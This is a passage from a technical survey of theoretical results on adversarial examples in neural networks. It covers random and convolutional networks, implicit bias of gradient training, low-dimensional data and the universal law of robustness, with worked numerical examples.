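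Some limit on depth is necessary, however. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the number of layers grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. A formula used by Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, helps explain this. In a wide random ReLU network, each layer changes the cosine u of the angle between two inputs to

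[u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π.

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0. The cosine between their representations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. The last layer of a very deep network therefore receives almost the same signal for every input, and the network is robust only because it classifies nearly every input the same way.

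*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, which is harder to show for wider networks. Montanari and Wu only needed it to be nearly linear along the gradient. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, so they split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. In a two-layer network, the part along x alone determines which units are active at x, so the perpendicular part remains an independent normal vector whose effect they could calculate.

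With activations other than ReLU, the length of the network's input x can matter. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that outputs zero unless its own input exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √d, nearly all units output zero and a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

### Rotating the weights instead of the input

These theorems fix the input and draw the weights at random, whereas the sphere theorem fixes the classifier and draws the input at random. The two settings are closely related when the weights are normally distributed. Rotating an input has the same effect on the products wⱼ·x as rotating all the weight vectors the opposite way, and a normal weight vector has the same distribution after any rotation. A random network therefore behaves at a fixed input as it does at a random point on the sphere through that input. If a network gives each of its two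 answers on a reasonable share of that sphere, then by the isoperimetric inequality almost every point on the sphere is close to points where the network gives each answer.

Daniely (2025) builds a short proof on this idea and extends it to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the input. Suppose there are n positions with c values, or channels, at each, so that d = cn. The filters' distribution stays the same if one rotation acts on the c channels at every position, but not under every rotation of all d coordinates. Daniely therefore applies an isoperimetric inequality to the group of rotations in c dimensions. If a set A contains a share μ(A) of these rotations, the share within a distance ε of A is at least

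1 − exp(−(c − 2)ε²μ(A)²/8),

where the distance between two rotations is the Euclidean distance between their matrices.

The argument also needs both answers to be common. This is immediate if every activation is odd, meaning that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), and c is even. Changing x to −x is then a rotation that reverses the output, so each answer covers half of the rotated inputs. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the network either outputs exactly zero at x or changes its answer within

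τ‖x‖/√(c − 2).

Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. There can be any number of later layers, of any width. This result has no exception for very deep networks, because an odd function cannot assign every input to the same class. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks of constant depth, with an extra logarithmic factor.

In general, the guaranteed distance shrinks with the number of channels c, not with the full dimension d. For "typical" inputs, such as random ones, it is shorter and reaches the order ‖x‖/√d if there are no more positions than channels. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for colour photographs, which have only three channels. A probability of 99 percent requires τ to be 13, so the general bound is smaller than ‖x‖ only if c is above 170.

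In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a bound of order ‖x‖/√d on the perturbation size, where d is the full input dimension, provided that most of the input's values are not close to zero. They also showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 95 percent. Their main tool is the Fourier transform. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so a layer's large matrix splits into small blocks. They bounded each block to show that no layer stretches a signal by more than a constant factor.

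The rest is similar to the two-layer calculation. Suppose the output at x is at most a, the gradient's length there is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance along the gradient changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.

This proof covers smooth activations but not ReLU. It requires a fixed number of layers and limits how much the layers can widen. The number of channels must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is 10.8 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so three colour channels may be too few.

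Daniely and Schacham argue that results on random networks differ from those of Fawzi and colleagues because the vulnerability comes from the network rather than from the data. Their theorem holds for any fixed input, so it also covers data for which some other classifier is robust. This is a real difference, but a random network is right only about half the time on a balanced two-class task. On a sphere, any classifier with a 50 percent error rate must have errors at the same order of distance as in their theorem. A trained network that makes few errors is a harder case.

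In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, scaling each image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. That distance fits the predicted order of magnitude, but the experiment used only one image size, so it does not test how the distance changes with d.

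### Why training can favour a fragile network

Theorems on trained networks use a result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about implicit bias, the tendency of training to select some of the many networks that fit the data. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss. Once the average training loss falls below 1/n for n training inputs, the weights keep growing, but their proportions converge to those of a stationary point of a constrained problem. The problem is to minimise the sum of the squared weights while every training output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the best solution.

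Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, applied this to training inputs that are nearly orthogonal. They proved that at every stationary point of the problem, a small perturbation can reverse the network's answer for each training input. Their proof uses the direction Σ yᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ = ±1 is the label of training input xᵢ. A step in this direction increases the input to every unit with a positive output weight and decreases the input to every unit with a negative one.

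An example with exactly perpendicular inputs shows why small weights tend to make a network fragile. It has 100 training inputs, 50 in each class, each of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions. Both networks in the table output exactly +1 or −1 on all of them. The pooled network has one unit per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's inputs. The other network has one unit per training input, with a threshold that keeps the unit's output at zero until x has moved at least halfway towards that input.

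| Network | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights | Shortest perturbation that changes the answer on a training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2 | 0.28 | 10 |
| One unit per input, with thresholds | 100 | 200 | 50 |

The robust network needs about 700 times as much total squared weight as the pooled network. Pooling saves weight because one unit handles 50 inputs, but it also lets an attacker combine small movements along all 100 inputs. In general, the pooled network changes its answer at a distance of ‖x‖/√n, so it becomes more fragile as the number of training inputs, n, grows. Relative to ‖x‖, this distance is of order 1/√d only if n is comparable to d.

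### Clusters and unmeasurably rare errors

The theorem of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir covers only perturbations of training inputs and requires fewer training inputs than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions. Its data consists of k Gaussian clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise within a cluster has standard deviation σ in every direction. The number of training inputs needs to exceed k by only a logarithmic factor and can be much larger than d.

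Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, gradient flow that reaches a low training loss converges to a network that has a small test error but can be made to reverse its answer on a test input by a perturbation much shorter than √d. This perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works for different test inputs and different trained networks. The theorem holds at any width, so adding hidden units does not help. The same data can be classified robustly, since Frei and colleagues also construct a two-layer network for it that withstands perturbations of order √d.

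The stated assumptions are strict at practical dimensions. When the noise level σ is 1, even two perpendicular clusters satisfy them only in about 1.4 million dimensions or more. When σ is 1/√d, which makes a cluster's radius about 1, at most 9 perpendicular clusters can satisfy them in 3,072 dimensions, and about 300 in 150,528 dimensions.

Adding noise to the earlier example shows how a fragile network can have a tiny test error. If each of the 100 inputs becomes the centre of a cluster with σ = 1, the pooled network's error rate is about 10⁻²³. For that error rate, the half-space formula for Gaussian noise gives a distance of 10, the same as in the table. The pooled network's nearest errors are therefore already as far away as its error rate allows. The robust network's can be farther away only because its error rate is even lower, below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

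Test error still limits the distance to the nearest error in this example, but no test could measure either network's error rate or distinguish the two networks. In the theorems on training, a far more robust network exists for the same data, and the function that gradient descent selects, rather than the error rate, limits the distance. The quadratic network on the concentric spheres also had errors too rare for sampling to find, but more training data removed them.

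### Directions in which the data does not vary

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Each gradient update to a hidden unit's weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so it also lies in that subspace. The component of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

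Moving an input away from the subspace then affects the network's output much as it would in a random network. Suppose the two-layer network from the start of this section keeps its output weights aⱼ, and about half its units are active. If the subspace's dimension is small compared with d, the gradient's component perpendicular to the subspace still has a length of about 0.7. Moving an input with an output of 5 by about 7 in a perpendicular direction can then cause an error, compared with an input length of 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

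Setting the perpendicular part of the weights to zero gives a better network, with the same outputs on the data but unaffected by perpendicular perturbations. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, brings the network closer to this one. These errors lie off the data, which is consistent with the earlier observation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that the gradients of trained networks return to their large initial values away from the training points.

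### Smoothness and the number of parameters

The universal law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, also relies on concentration of measure but links smoothness to the size of a model. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) summarises the law for concentrated data with inputs of length about 1. If a model with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A smooth function is nearly constant on concentrated data, so it is very unlikely to match a given pattern of noise, and only a large family of functions is likely to contain one that does. Keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed requires about nd parameters, which would be about 150 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 if those images met the concentration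 assumption. Peter extends the law to data with weaker concentration, mixtures of different distributions, models with several outputs, and samples that depend on one another.

The law's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The theorem of Frei and colleagues shows that a network of any width can still be fragile, even with enough parameters to meet the condition. Peter also cites work by Bombari and co-authors (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. In random-feature models, where training adjusts only the output layer, adding parameters never made the model robust. In a linearised model of network training with even activations, about nd parameters were enough for robustness.

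A Lipschitz constant measures the steepest change anywhere, which may be far from typical inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is closer to D(E). The result applies to a finite family of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the family's size and is at least n. If even the best classifier in the family has a nonzero error rate, and another classifier's training error is clearly below that rate, then under mild conditions the average distance to that second classifier's boundary is at most of the order of √(p/(nd)). When p is about n, this is again 1/√d. This bound rises with the size of the family, whereas the bound on the sphere rises only as test error falls.
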